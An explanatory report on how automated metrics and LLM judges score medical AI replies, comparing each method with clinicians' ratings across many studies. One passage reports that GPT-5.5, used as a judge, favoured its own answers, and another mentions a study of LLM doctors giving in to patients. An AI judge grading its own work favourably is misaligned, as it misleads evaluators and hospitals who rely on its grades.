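- "Lay him on his side. Do not give him water."
- "Lay him on his back. Then give him some water."

According to the Health Encyclopedia's first-aid entry *Unconsciousness*, rescuers should roll an unconscious person who is breathing onto one side, unless they suspect a spinal injury, and give no food or drink. The first reply follows this advice, but the second could make the man choke.

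### Readability formulas and tone classifiers

Flesch Reading Ease estimates how easy a text is to read from the length of its sentences and words:

$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. Plain English scores between 60 and 70, and text that only university graduates can comfortably read scores below 30. Each reply to the caller has ten words, two sentences and eleven syllables, so both get the same score:

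$$206.835 - 1.015 \times 5 - 84.6 \times 1.1 \approx 108.7$$

Shuffling the words within each sentence wouldn't change the score either. The formula also penalises long words even when a patient needs them. "Take your tablets." scores 91.0 and "Take your amlodipine." scores 34.6, although a patient with four kinds of tablets needs to know the drug's name.

Sentiment, emotion and politeness classifiers are language models trained on labelled examples. For each reply, the classifier calculates the probability of each label, such as "polite" or "impolite", so what counts as polite depends on the training examples. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulated emergency calls with one LLM as the caller and another as the dispatcher. It scored the dispatcher's tone with a sentiment classifier trained on tweets and a politeness classifier trained on synthetic customer-service conversations.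 The politeness classifier labelled 60% of the dispatcher's messages polite, 30% somewhat polite and none impolite. These figures show how the messages compare with good customer service, which may not be what a frightened caller needs.

An older study, *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, shows more clearly what such a classifier learns. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) collected politeness ratings for almost 11,000 requests from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Raters, who imagined that each request came from a co-worker by email, judged requests with "could you" or "would you" more polite than average. They judged requests that began with "please" less polite, probably because "Please do this" is still a command. A classifier trained on the Wikipedia requests correctly sorted 84% of them into polite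 and impolite, but only 68% of those from Stack Exchange. Human raters managed 81% on the Stack Exchange requests, and guessing would give 50%. These tests covered only the most and least polite quarters of the requests, so they don't show how the classifier handles ordinary ones.

Newer classifiers use better language models but still learn from whatever examples their developers choose. Both replies to the caller are bare commands, and a classifier trained on office requests would probably score both lower than "Would you mind laying him on his side?", which wastes time in an emergency. A sentiment classifier might rate the safe reply lower than the other because it contains "do not".

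### Word overlap: BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. BLEU (2002) was designed for machine translation and ROUGE (2004) for summaries.

ROUGE-1 counts single words. Its precision is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and its recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output. The two are usually combined into an F1 score:

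$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. BLEU combines the precision for single words ($p_1$) with the precision for runs of two, three and four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

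The factor $BP$ lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference.

Suppose a doctor wrote the safe reply to the caller as the reference. The table gives the scores against that reference for the unsafe reply and for another safe reply, "Turn the patient onto one side and keep fluids away from his mouth."

| Reply | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: on his back, with water | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
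| Safe, in other words | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The unsafe reply shares seven of its ten words with the reference, while the safe rewording shares only "side" and "his". Counting words gives "not" and "him" the same weight.

Using several references makes a good reply more likely to resemble one of them, but someone has to write them all. CIDEr, a related metric for image captions, was designed to use many references per image. In *WILSON* (2026), a study of software that describes pathology slides, each caption had only one reference, and CIDEr stayed near zero even for clinically accurate captions.

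### Embedding similarity

Embedding metrics give credit for different words with similar meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word or passage, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The best-known metric of this kind is BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019).

BERTScore first computes an embedding for every token (a word or part of a word) in the reference and in the output, taking the surrounding words into account. For each token, it then finds the most similar token in the other text. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Finally, it averages these best matches. For a reference with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and an output with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

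$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \cos(x_i, y_j)$$

and the F1 score combines them as before. On the outputs of 363 translation and captioning systems, BERTScore correlated better with human judgements than earlier metrics did.

The reworded safe reply would do better on BERTScore than on ROUGE, since "fluids" is close to "water". The unsafe reply would probably still outscore it, because most of its words are identical to the reference's and "back" appears in similar contexts to "side".

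Negation causes the same problem in medical text. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared three embedding models, one of them adapted to medicine, on short phrases from medical reports.

| Phrases compared | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | embeddinggemma-300m-medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Renal cell carcinoma" and "RCC" | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
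| "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

The medical model was much better at matching the abbreviation to its full form, but it also rated opposite statements as more alike than the other two models did. The study recommends recording such findings in fixed categories instead, so that rules can handle the negation.

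*LexFlip* (2026) found a similar weakness on legal text. It reversed the legal meaning of French sentences with small edits, such as changing "must" to "may". BERTScore gave the reversed sentences 0.982, compared with 1.000 for identical sentences and 0.193 for unrelated ones. Reversing the meaning lowered the score by only about 2% of the range between identical and unrelated.

In *MedMeta* (2026), six LLM set-ups wrote the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, once from the correct studies and once from negated versions. BERTScore averaged between 0.835 and 0.855 for conclusions based on the correct studies and between 0.840 and 0.845 for those based on the negated versions. *MedMeta* treats these scores as nearly identical, while *WILSON* considers gaps of 0.01 to 0.02 meaningful because BERTScores bunch together at the high end. Only a comparison with human ratings could show how much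 a gap of 0.02 matters.

Training can partly correct the problem. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, trained a metric called NegBLEURT on tens of thousands of sentence pairs, many of which differed by a negation. In a test with deliberately damaged translations, negating a sentence lowered NegBLEURT's score by 0.93, but replacing its numbers lowered the score by only 0.09, so a metric like this could still miss a tenfold dosing error.

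### Where similarity scores broke down

In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six open-source LLMs on records from Lausanne University Hospital. In one task, the models proposed diagnoses and treatments for ten neurology patients, and the team first tried to score these proposals against the clinicians' notes. The notes were terse and full of local abbreviations, so ROUGE measured little overlap even where the meaning was the same. Embedding similarity was also unreliable, because the models' answers and the notes had different structures. The team abandoned both metrics for this task and had three clinicians rate the answers.

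One study kept ROUGE for summaries of discharge letters but added a penalty for length. Its version of ROUGE measured recall, which a model can raise by writing more. Meditron3 had the highest raw score, 0.287, with summaries that averaged 412 words when the prompt asked for about 300. The penalty cut Meditron3's score to 0.144 and put Llama3.1 first with 0.169.

The same study used embeddings to judge translations of discharge letters from French into English. Three embedding models all ranked Phi4 first. Clinicians gave Phi4 middling ratings and preferred Falcon3, Mistral-small and Llama3.1, although Llama3.1 ranked fifth of six by embedding similarity. The metrics and the clinicians agreed on the worst model, Meditron3-Phi4, which cut its translations short and added invented content to 11 of 20 letters. The sample was small and each clinician read different letters, but the pattern is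 plausible because an embedding of a whole letter will change a lot if half the text is missing and very little if one drug name is wrong.

Two automated metrics can also disagree about which model is best. *Expert evaluation of large language models for clinical dialogue summarization* (Fraile Navarro, Coiera and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' summaries of clinical conversations. ROUGE ranked a fine-tuned model (one with extra training for a particular task) first and ChatGPT last, but UniEval ranked ChatGPT first for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. UniEval's score is the probability that a trained language model answers "yes" to a question such as "Is this a coherent summary?"

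Clinicians compared the summaries with one written by a clinician and also rated ChatGPT highest for coherence, consistency, fluency and overall clinical use. The fine-tuned model probably scored better on ROUGE because it had learned the style of the reference summaries. The comparison included only five models, so the best one getting the top UniEval score is weak evidence that UniEval could be used to identify a bad summary.

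Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar conflict in *When Metrics Disagree*, but their evidence is much thinner. They fine-tuned Llama 2, released in 2023, on 5,000 doctor–patient exchanges that ChatGPT had generated. On 84 test exchanges, fine-tuning raised BLEU from 0.003 to 0.022 and ROUGE-1 from 0.18 to 0.22. But when GPT-4 graded both models' answers to 20 questions, it gave the original model slightly higher marks for accuracy, comprehensiveness, helpfulness and relevance.

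The paper calls the disagreement between the metrics profound, but none of the differences in GPT-4's scores was statistically significant, and 20 questions are too few to detect a modest difference. Overlap may have risen only because the fine-tuned model had learned ChatGPT's phrasing, since ChatGPT also wrote the reference answers. No clinician rated the replies, so the study can't show whether either metric was right.

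Similarity scores can still be useful for comparing systems. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six models summarised patients' records for radiologists. The researchers had no perfect summaries to use as references, so they compared each summary with the full record. They judged the metrics poorly suited to this because a summary is always much shorter than its source. But this difference in length lowers every model's score and need not change their order. Based on the study's averages, ROUGE-1 ranked the models almost exactly as the experts did for relevance (a Spearman correlation of 0.94), and BERTScore's ranking differed from the experts' only in a tie for first place.

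Agreement can be far weaker on single outputs. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (*Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*) had experts rate the diagnoses that GPT-3.5 produced from 186 hospital progress notes, and compared the ratings with ten automated metrics. ROUGE-L had a Spearman correlation of 0.11 with the experts' accuracy scores. The best metric, a version of BERTScore trained on a medical vocabulary, reached 0.19, and four of the ten had negative correlations. GPT-3.5 is old, but the result is mainly about the metrics, which are still in use. The references may also have lowered the correlations, because they listed only the diagnoses in the treating team's plan, and an expert could find others plausible.

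BLEU and ROUGE are now mostly secondary metrics. *StethoLM* (2026), a study of software that interprets heart and lung sounds, puts ROUGE-1 in an appendix and relies on BERTScore and an LLM judge. *MedMeta* rejects BERTScore as well and uses an LLM judge with a rubric. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* still reports BLEU and ROUGE among eight automated metrics, but also includes physician reviews.

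### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To check a reply, software can split it into sentences and test each one against a source, such as a guideline or the patient's record. Entailment classifiers are more sensitive to negation than similarity metrics are, because developers train them on labelled pairs in which a single "not" can change the correct answer.

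In *LexFlip*, reversing a sentence's legal meaning lowered the entailment classifier's score by 67% of the gap between its scores for identical and unrelated sentences, compared with 2% for BERTScore. The classifier ranked 93.3% of the items correctly, but its raw scores were less dependable. Sentences paired with themselves averaged only about 0.78 for entailment, so a hospital that flagged every sentence below 0.80 would flag many faithful ones. Deleting a negation lowered the score by 0.333 on average, but changing "may" to "must" lowered it by only 0.167.

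The result for the two replies to the caller depends on what the premise includes. If it includes the caller's message and the first-aid guide, a good classifier should find that "give him some water" contradicts the guide's rule against giving an unconscious person anything to drink. If the premise is only the caller's message, neither reply follows from it or contradicts it, so the classifier has no basis for telling them apart.

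Entailment classifiers also miss omissions. The reply "Keep him warm" agrees with the first-aid guide and would get an excellent score, even though it leaves out everything urgent. An evaluator can reverse the test by checking whether the reply covers each sentence of the guide, but this penalises a short reply for leaving out advice that the caller doesn't need.

A true statement can also fail the test if the source doesn't contain it. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* used a consistency metric called SCALE to compare notes written by an LLM and by physicians against the source notes. The LLM's notes averaged 0.691 and the physicians' 0.456. The physicians may have been less accurate, but they may also have written down things they learned at the bedside. SCALE can't distinguish between these explanations, because in both cases the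 statement has no support in the source.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing instructions, the reply and usually a rubric. The evaluator can add the patient's question, a reference answer, a guideline or the patient's record. The judge generates a grade, often with a short explanation. For the emergency call, a rubric might require the reply to tell the caller to put the man on his side and to warn against giving him a drink. The safe reply meets both criteria and the unsafe one meets neither, and a current LLM would very probably grade both replies correctly even without a reference answer.

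LLM judges give different kinds of grades. In *StethoLM*, the judge compares an answer with a reference and marks the two as clinically consistent or not. This catches an answer that correctly reports an abnormal sound but names the wrong disease, which BERTScore might rate highly. The judge in *DischargeSim* (2025), a simulation of conversations with patients leaving hospital, grades language delivery and human-centred communication as well as content. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, each judge compares two anonymous summaries and picks the better one or declares a tie. The summary it picks may still be unsafe.

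A reference answer reduces the medical knowledge an LLM judge needs, but the judge may then mark down a sound reply that takes a different approach. Without a reference answer, the judge relies on its training, which makes it more likely to share errors with the LLM being evaluated.

The rubric can also leave something out. Suppose the caller mentions that his father fell off a ladder. According to the first-aid guide, if rescuers suspect a spinal injury and the person vomits, they should roll the whole body at once while supporting the neck and back. "Lay him on his side" is no longer adequate, but it still meets both of the rubric's criteria. A judge allowed to add its own objections might notice the problem, but its grades would be less predictable.

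An LLM judge can in principle detect any type of fault if its prompt contains the relevant facts. Anyone can work out from a readability formula's definition which errors it will miss. An LLM judge has no such definition, so evaluators have to measure its reliability by testing it against experts on the kind of reply it will grade.

Pooling a jury's verdicts, by majority vote or by averaging, evens out random variation between grades. It can't remove an error that all the judges share, and the gain may be small even when they differ. *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, a trade-press article about a 2025 study, reports that a multi-agent LLM set-up did no better than the best single judge and was more complex to run. For the 84-year-old who stopped her blood pressure tablets, adding her record to one judge's prompt would help more than adding two more judges, because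 the information about her falls is only in the record.

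## Four uses of a score, and the evidence each one needs

Whether an automated metric is valid depends on how its scores will be used. The American professional standards for educational and psychological tests, which Shepard (2016) quotes, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores "for proposed uses of tests". Shepard argues that researchers must therefore check a test for each specific purpose. A reading test can be precise enough to compare two schools but too imprecise to decide whether one child should repeat a year.

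A hospital can use a metric in place of expert ratings in four ways.

| Use | Typical question | What the metric must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Which of these systems is better? | Put the systems in the same order as the experts do |
| Estimating average quality | What share of this system's replies would experts pass? | Have no net leniency or severity, so that its errors cancel out |
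| Deciding on one reply | Can this reply go to this patient? | Agree with the experts case by case |
| Raising an alarm | Is this one of the rare harmful replies? | Have high sensitivity, meaning that it flags nearly all the harmful replies |

### An example with three systems

Suppose three systems each answer four questions, and both the experts and a metric score the replies from 1 to 5.

| System | Experts' ratings of replies 1 to 4 | Metric's scores for the same replies | Average (both) |
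|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2.0 |
| B | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| C | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 3.5 |

The averages match exactly, so the system-level correlation is 1, but within each system the correlation between the metric and the experts is 0. The experts thought replies 1 and 2 from system A were bad, while the metric gave its lowest scores to replies 1 and 3. It therefore found one of the two bad replies, which is also the average result of picking two of the four at random.

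Pooling all twelve replies hides the problem. The variance of the scores is 0.39 between systems and 0.50 within them, and only the between-system part is common to the metric and the experts:

$$r = \frac{0.39 + 0}{0.39 + 0.50} \approx 0.44$$

A paper could report this as moderate case-level agreement, although the metric knows nothing about a reply except which system wrote it.

A judge that rates every reply one point too high puts the systems and the replies in the right order but gets the pass rates wrong. If a reply needs a 4 to pass, the experts pass none of A's replies, none of B's and half of C's, while the judge passes half of A's, half of B's and all of C's. Subtracting one point from the judge's scores would fix every pass rate, but no such adjustment could correct the metric in the table.

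Real judges are rarely lenient by the same amount at every level of quality, and this can also make a ranking wrong. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that if a judge treats all systems alike, its scores are enough to recover their ranking when there are two score levels, but not necessarily when there are three or more. Suppose replies can be bad (1 point), fair (2 points) or good (3 points), and a judge scores bad replies correctly but gives both fair and good ones a 3. A system whose replies are all fair has a true average of 2.0, and one with 60% good and 40% bad replies has a true average of 2.2. The judge gives them 3.0 and 2.2, which reverses their order.

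### How well judges rank systems

A judge can be accurate on single replies and still rank systems wrongly, because its errors may favour one system. Suppose experts pass 80 of 100 replies from one system and 76 of 100 from another. A judge that wrongly passes ten of the second system's replies, and makes no other mistakes, is right 95% of the time but puts the second system first, with 86 passes to 80. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) make this point in *JuStRank*, where they tested how well 48 judges ranked 63 systems. They compared the judges' rankings with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies.

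Such comparisons usually use Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best judge in JuStRank reached 0.83, so it ordered roughly nine in ten pairs as the voters did.

Newer judges don't all do as well. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five of them judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. The judges had low agreement with single votes (median kappa 0.22). The tau for the resulting rankings ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although the kappas of those two were only 0.27 and 0.30. Tau can be high when kappa is low partly because single votes are noisy and the noise averages out over many votes. The votes also record what users liked, which may not be what was correct. Still, a team with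 no human ratings of its own could not have known whether it had picked a judge like Haiku or one like Luna.

Ranking is easier when the systems differ a lot. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three LLM judges ranked 32 models almost identically (a Spearman correlation of 0.99), while their scores for single outputs correlated at 0.72. The models ranged from ones with no training in following instructions to advanced reasoning models, and the study compared the judges with one another, not with people. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) looked only at systems of similar quality, the situation a hospital faces when choosing between three good products, and found that every judge's correlation with human judgements was low.

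*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) also found that LLM judges generally agreed with specialists on the best medical AI tool but not on the order of the rest. The average rank correlation with the specialists (tau) was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. A jury of LLM judges scored −0.07, lower than Gemini or Claude alone.

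The choice of summary measure also matters. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of document search in Brazilian Portuguese, found that an LLM judge labelled too many documents relevant. Its labels could still be used to compare search systems on measures that reward putting relevant documents near the top, but not on measures that only count the relevant documents in the first ten.

### Ranking 28 systems that answered patients' questions

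Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, tested much simpler metrics for ranking. Each of their 100 cases paired a question about a hospital stay, taken from a public health forum, with an excerpt from a matching hospital note. In one case, a relative asks whether an 88-year-old woman needed the antibiotics she was given after a head injury, and the note records that she was developing pneumonia. Clinicians wrote a 75-word answer to each question, and so did each of 28 AI systems, for a total of 2,800 AI responses.

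Three medical students rated every response on whether it answered the question, whether it used the evidence in the note, and whether it used general medical knowledge. The researchers ranked the systems by these ratings and, separately, by each automated metric. Most of the metrics measured how similar a response was to a reference, which was either the clinician's answer or a substitute made of the patient's question and the note's essential sentences. The table gives the metric whose ranking came closest to the students' ranking. Each tau is a range because the researchers combined the students' ratings in two ways.

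| Dimension | Closest metric | Reference | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | BERTScore | Clinicians' answers | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Uses the evidence | SARI (a word-overlap metric) | Question and note sentences | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Uses medical knowledge | BERTScore | Clinicians' answers | 0.48 to 0.55 |

The paper describes the automated rankings as closely matching the human ones, which somewhat overstates the agreement. With 28 systems there are 378 pairs, and a tau of 0.56 means BERTScore ordered about 83 of them the opposite way from the human ranking. That level of agreement is good enough to discard weak systems but not to choose between two strong ones. These are also the best results from a long list of metrics, so a team that must choose a metric in advance should expect somewhat lower agreement.

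Without the clinicians' answers, SARI and BLEU ranked systems poorly on answering the question. Similarity to the note gave a tau of about −0.4 with either metric, so systems whose responses looked more like the note tended to answer the question worse. The students' most common reason for a low rating was that a response rephrased the note without addressing what the patient had asked. Of the 28 systems, one had both the highest average similarity to the note and the lowest to the clinicians' answers, which is consistent with mostly copying the note. On the evidence dimension, a single statement supported by the note was enough for a "yes", so copying did no harm, which probably explains why SARI did well there.

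The clinicians only had to write 100 short answers, which can be reused for every new system, whereas the students made 8,400 judgements per dimension. But ranking by hand can take fewer judgements. When the researchers used one student's rating per response instead of three, the ranking for answering the question barely changed (a tau of 0.96). This figure is somewhat too high because the single ratings were among the three, but it is far above what any metric achieved.

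Soni and Demner-Fushman report that agreement was weaker on individual scores than on rankings, but give no figures. The students didn't agree closely with one another, with Fleiss's kappas of 0.35, 0.22 and 0.16 for the three dimensions, and practising clinicians might have rated differently. The study therefore supports using these metrics only for rough rankings. Soni and Demner-Fushman recommend using them for screening and comparison, and keeping experts for ambiguous or high-risk responses.

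### Estimating an average

To estimate a pass rate, a metric has to get the level of the scores right as well as their order. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges and two independent clinicians labelled the same 50 responses as appropriate or not. One clinician passed 52% of the responses and the other passed 70%, while the judges passed 66% to 84%. Compared with the first clinician, every judge was lenient, by 14 to 32 percentage points, but compared with the second, the strictest judge was slightly severe. A judge's measured leniency therefore depends on whose standard is used, which has to be decided first.

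A judge's leniency can also change with the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared three LLM judges with physicians on five sets of medical cases. GPT-5 was the most lenient judge on difficult cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but on another set of diagnostic cases its scores averaged 59%, compared with 74% for physicians. A correction based on the journal's cases would have moved GPT-5's scores on the second set further from the physicians' scores.

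The remedy is calibration. Experts rate a sample, and the evaluator uses their ratings to convert the judge's scale into theirs, separately for each task. (A statistician can also use such a sample to correct the average directly.)

### Deciding on one reply

For decisions about single replies, an evaluator has to check agreement among the replies the metric will have to tell apart. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all the replies, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Most of the variation lay between prompts, because some prompts tend to get poor replies from every system. The same effect appeared in the three-system example, with systems in place of prompts.

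Choosing the reply that GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. GPT-5 used about 20 different scores, so two replies to the same prompt often tied. Asking it to compare two replies directly raised the share to 61% in a separate test with 7,000 pairs, although 500 of those pairs included a deliberately bad reply. The reference scores came with the dataset rather than from experts, so the percentages may not hold in medicine. The gap between the two correlations doesn't depend on the subject.

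A metric's agreement rate also depends on whether it has to match at least one expert or the majority. Li and colleagues found 13 health care studies that reported how often an LLM judge and experts gave the same verdict, and the median was 83%. In one of these studies, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. A hospital that wants to send replies without review needs the rate of agreement with the majority.

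### Raising an alarm

Overall agreement with experts is very weak evidence that a scorer works as an alarm. When only 10 of 1,000 replies are harmful, a scorer that approves every reply misses all 10 but still agrees with the experts 99% of the time.

Sensitivity is hard to measure because it depends only on the harmful replies. A metric that catches 74% of them would still catch ten out of ten about one time in twenty, so even a perfect result on ten harmful replies is weak evidence of high sensitivity. If 1% of replies are harmful, experts have to read about 1,000 to find ten, unless the evaluators add harmful examples.

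Combining judges by majority vote can make an alarm less sensitive. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a study of simulated emergency consultations, three LLM judges voted on whether an LLM doctor had given in to the patient. Their majority verdict agreed almost perfectly with two physicians (kappas of 0.96 and 0.94). But the majority verdict was never "avoidance", a rarer label that the physicians did use. One judge assigned it to 7.4% of conversations, and the other two outvoted it every time. An alarm may work better if it flags a reply whenever any one judge objects, even though this produces more false alarms.

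### A jury on 300 hospital cases

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) reports results that bear on all four uses. A jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored 3,334 diagnoses for 300 cases from South African public hospitals. Most of the diagnoses came from LLMs and the rest from the doctors on the ward. Panels of two specialists diagnosed each case themselves, then scored 330 of the 3,334 diagnoses from 1 to 5 for the main diagnosis, the differential diagnosis (the list of other possible causes), the reasoning and the patient's safety. The jury received the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer, so the method saves experts' time on scoring but not on diagnosing.

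The jury's scores averaged 0.89 to 1.27 points below the panels', depending on the dimension. The researchers corrected this afterwards with isotonic regression, which replaces each judge's score with the expert score that best fits it. For example, if diagnoses that o3 scored 2 had received an average of 3.2 from the panels, a 2 from o3 would become a 3.2. The fitted curve can take any shape as long as it never falls as the judge's score rises. To test the method, the researchers repeatedly fitted the curve on four fifths of the diagnoses and applied it to the remaining fifth.

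| Jury compared with the panels | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall (points) | 0.89 to 1.27 | 0.00 |
| Typical error per diagnosis (points) | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Case-level Spearman correlation | 0.52 to 0.68 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Kendall's tau for eight sources of diagnoses | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Ranking is the best-supported use. A tau of 0.78 among eight sources means about three of the 28 pairs were in the wrong order. According to the paper, the panels themselves could barely separate three of the sources.

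The evidence for using the score to estimate averages is good, but more limited than an average error of zero might imply. Isotonic regression removes the average error almost by design, as long as the new diagnoses resemble those used to fit the curve. The overall error can also be zero when the jury scores one system too high and another too low. A companion study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), used the calibrated jury to compare ten models, but the panels had scored no diagnoses from four of them.

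Calibration didn't correct the order of single diagnoses, since a curve that never falls can't move a bad diagnosis below a good one. An error of 1.0 to 1.3 points is the difference between a mediocre diagnosis and a good one, which is too large for decisions about one patient. Human experts also struggled to score single diagnoses consistently. When second panels re-scored 30 of the diagnoses, their scores had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.40 with the first panels' scores, though with margins of error of about 0.3 or more either way. The jury's scores were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the scoring 30 times, with average standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.54 points depending on the model and dimension, but they tested this on only three diagnoses.

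For the alarm, the study counted severe errors, which were diagnoses that the panel rated 1 or 2 for safety and the other scorer rated at least three points higher. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the risky diagnoses (four of about 95) and the second panels on 16.7% (probably two of twelve). The comparison is fragile because only a few of the second panels' 30 diagnoses were risky.

The definition also excludes smaller misses, such as a diagnosis that the panel rated 2 for safety and the jury rated 4, although a hospital would want to know about it. A harsh scorer will also make few of the errors that do count, and one that rated everything 1 would make none. The 4.2% comes from the uncalibrated scores, which were nearly a point too low for safety. Calibration raises them, so the calibrated jury may miss more dangerous diagnoses, and anyone who wants to use it as an alarm would have to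 count its errors again.

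## The argument that equal agreement justifies replacement

Studies that validate an LLM judge usually report how closely it agrees with experts, and many also report how closely the experts agree with one another. If the two figures are about equal, it is tempting to conclude that the judge can do an expert's job. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Expert ratings are the accepted standard for judging the output.
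2. Hospitals and researchers accept one qualified expert as a rater.
3. The judge agrees with the experts at least as well as they agree with one another.
4. Therefore the judge may replace an expert.

The argument is appealing because it holds the automated judge to a fair standard. Nobody can agree perfectly with several clinicians who disagree among themselves, so a hospital that rejected a judge for any disagreement would have to reject its clinicians too. If the judge is as good as a clinician, its speed and low cost are reason enough to use it instead.

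### Three validations in medicine

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested automated judges on LLM-written summaries of patients' earlier visits, meant for a doctor about to see the patient. A panel of seven physicians had already scored 200 such summaries on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The team used 160 summaries to develop the judges and 40 to test them. Each judge received the same notes, summary and rubric as the physicians and scored every summary seven times. The team compared the median of those seven scores with the physicians' median.

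The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples in its prompt, reached an ICC of 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). It took 22 seconds per summary and cost about five US cents, while a physician took ten minutes. Replacing one physician with the judge did not significantly change the panel's ICC. On a second task, in which LLMs had listed patients' diagnoses, the judge's ICC was 0.710 across 31 summaries.

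*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compares an LLM judge with physicians on 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and an AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic. Two physicians independently sorted the exchanges into four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it correctly, and then settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers refined the judge's prompt on 132 invented questions and then left it unchanged. The judge chose the same category as the physicians for 1,196 exchanges (93.1% agreement, kappa 0.852). Their estimates of the assistant's accuracy were also close, at 71.1% for the judge and 72.2% for the physicians.

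*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) checked VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each of 90 conversations between chatbots and LLMs playing users. They rated five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". Agreement among the clinicians, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. A GPT-4o judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, and three other LLMs scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

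In all three studies the judge worked from the same written criteria as the experts, which probably helped. The Mayo Clinic study also cites a 2025 study by Grolleau and colleagues, in which a jury that checked facts in clinical summaries agreed with a panel of physicians at a kappa of about 0.81. The jury was statistically non-inferior to a single human evaluator, meaning it was not worse by more than a set margin.

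### One expert or a panel

In the VERA-MH study, the judge's 0.81 can't be compared directly with the clinicians' 0.77, because the clinicians' figure measures agreement between individuals, while the judge's measures agreement with a consensus. A consensus is less noisy than any one clinician's ratings, because the other two clinicians can outvote a mistake or an idiosyncratic rating.

The effect is easiest to calculate for correlations. If a judge correlates with each single expert at $r_{JE}$, and the experts correlate with one another at $r_{EE}$, the judge's correlation with the mean of $k$ experts is

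$$r = r_{JE}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r_{EE}}}$$

Suppose four experts correlate at 0.50 with one another, and the judge also correlates at 0.50 with each of them. The judge is then exactly as good as a fifth expert, but its correlation with the four experts' mean is $0.50 \times \sqrt{4/2.5} \approx 0.63$. A worse judge that correlates at only 0.40 with each expert would still correlate at 0.51 with the mean and appear to match the experts' 0.50. A fair threshold here is 0.63, the correlation a fifth expert would have with the mean.

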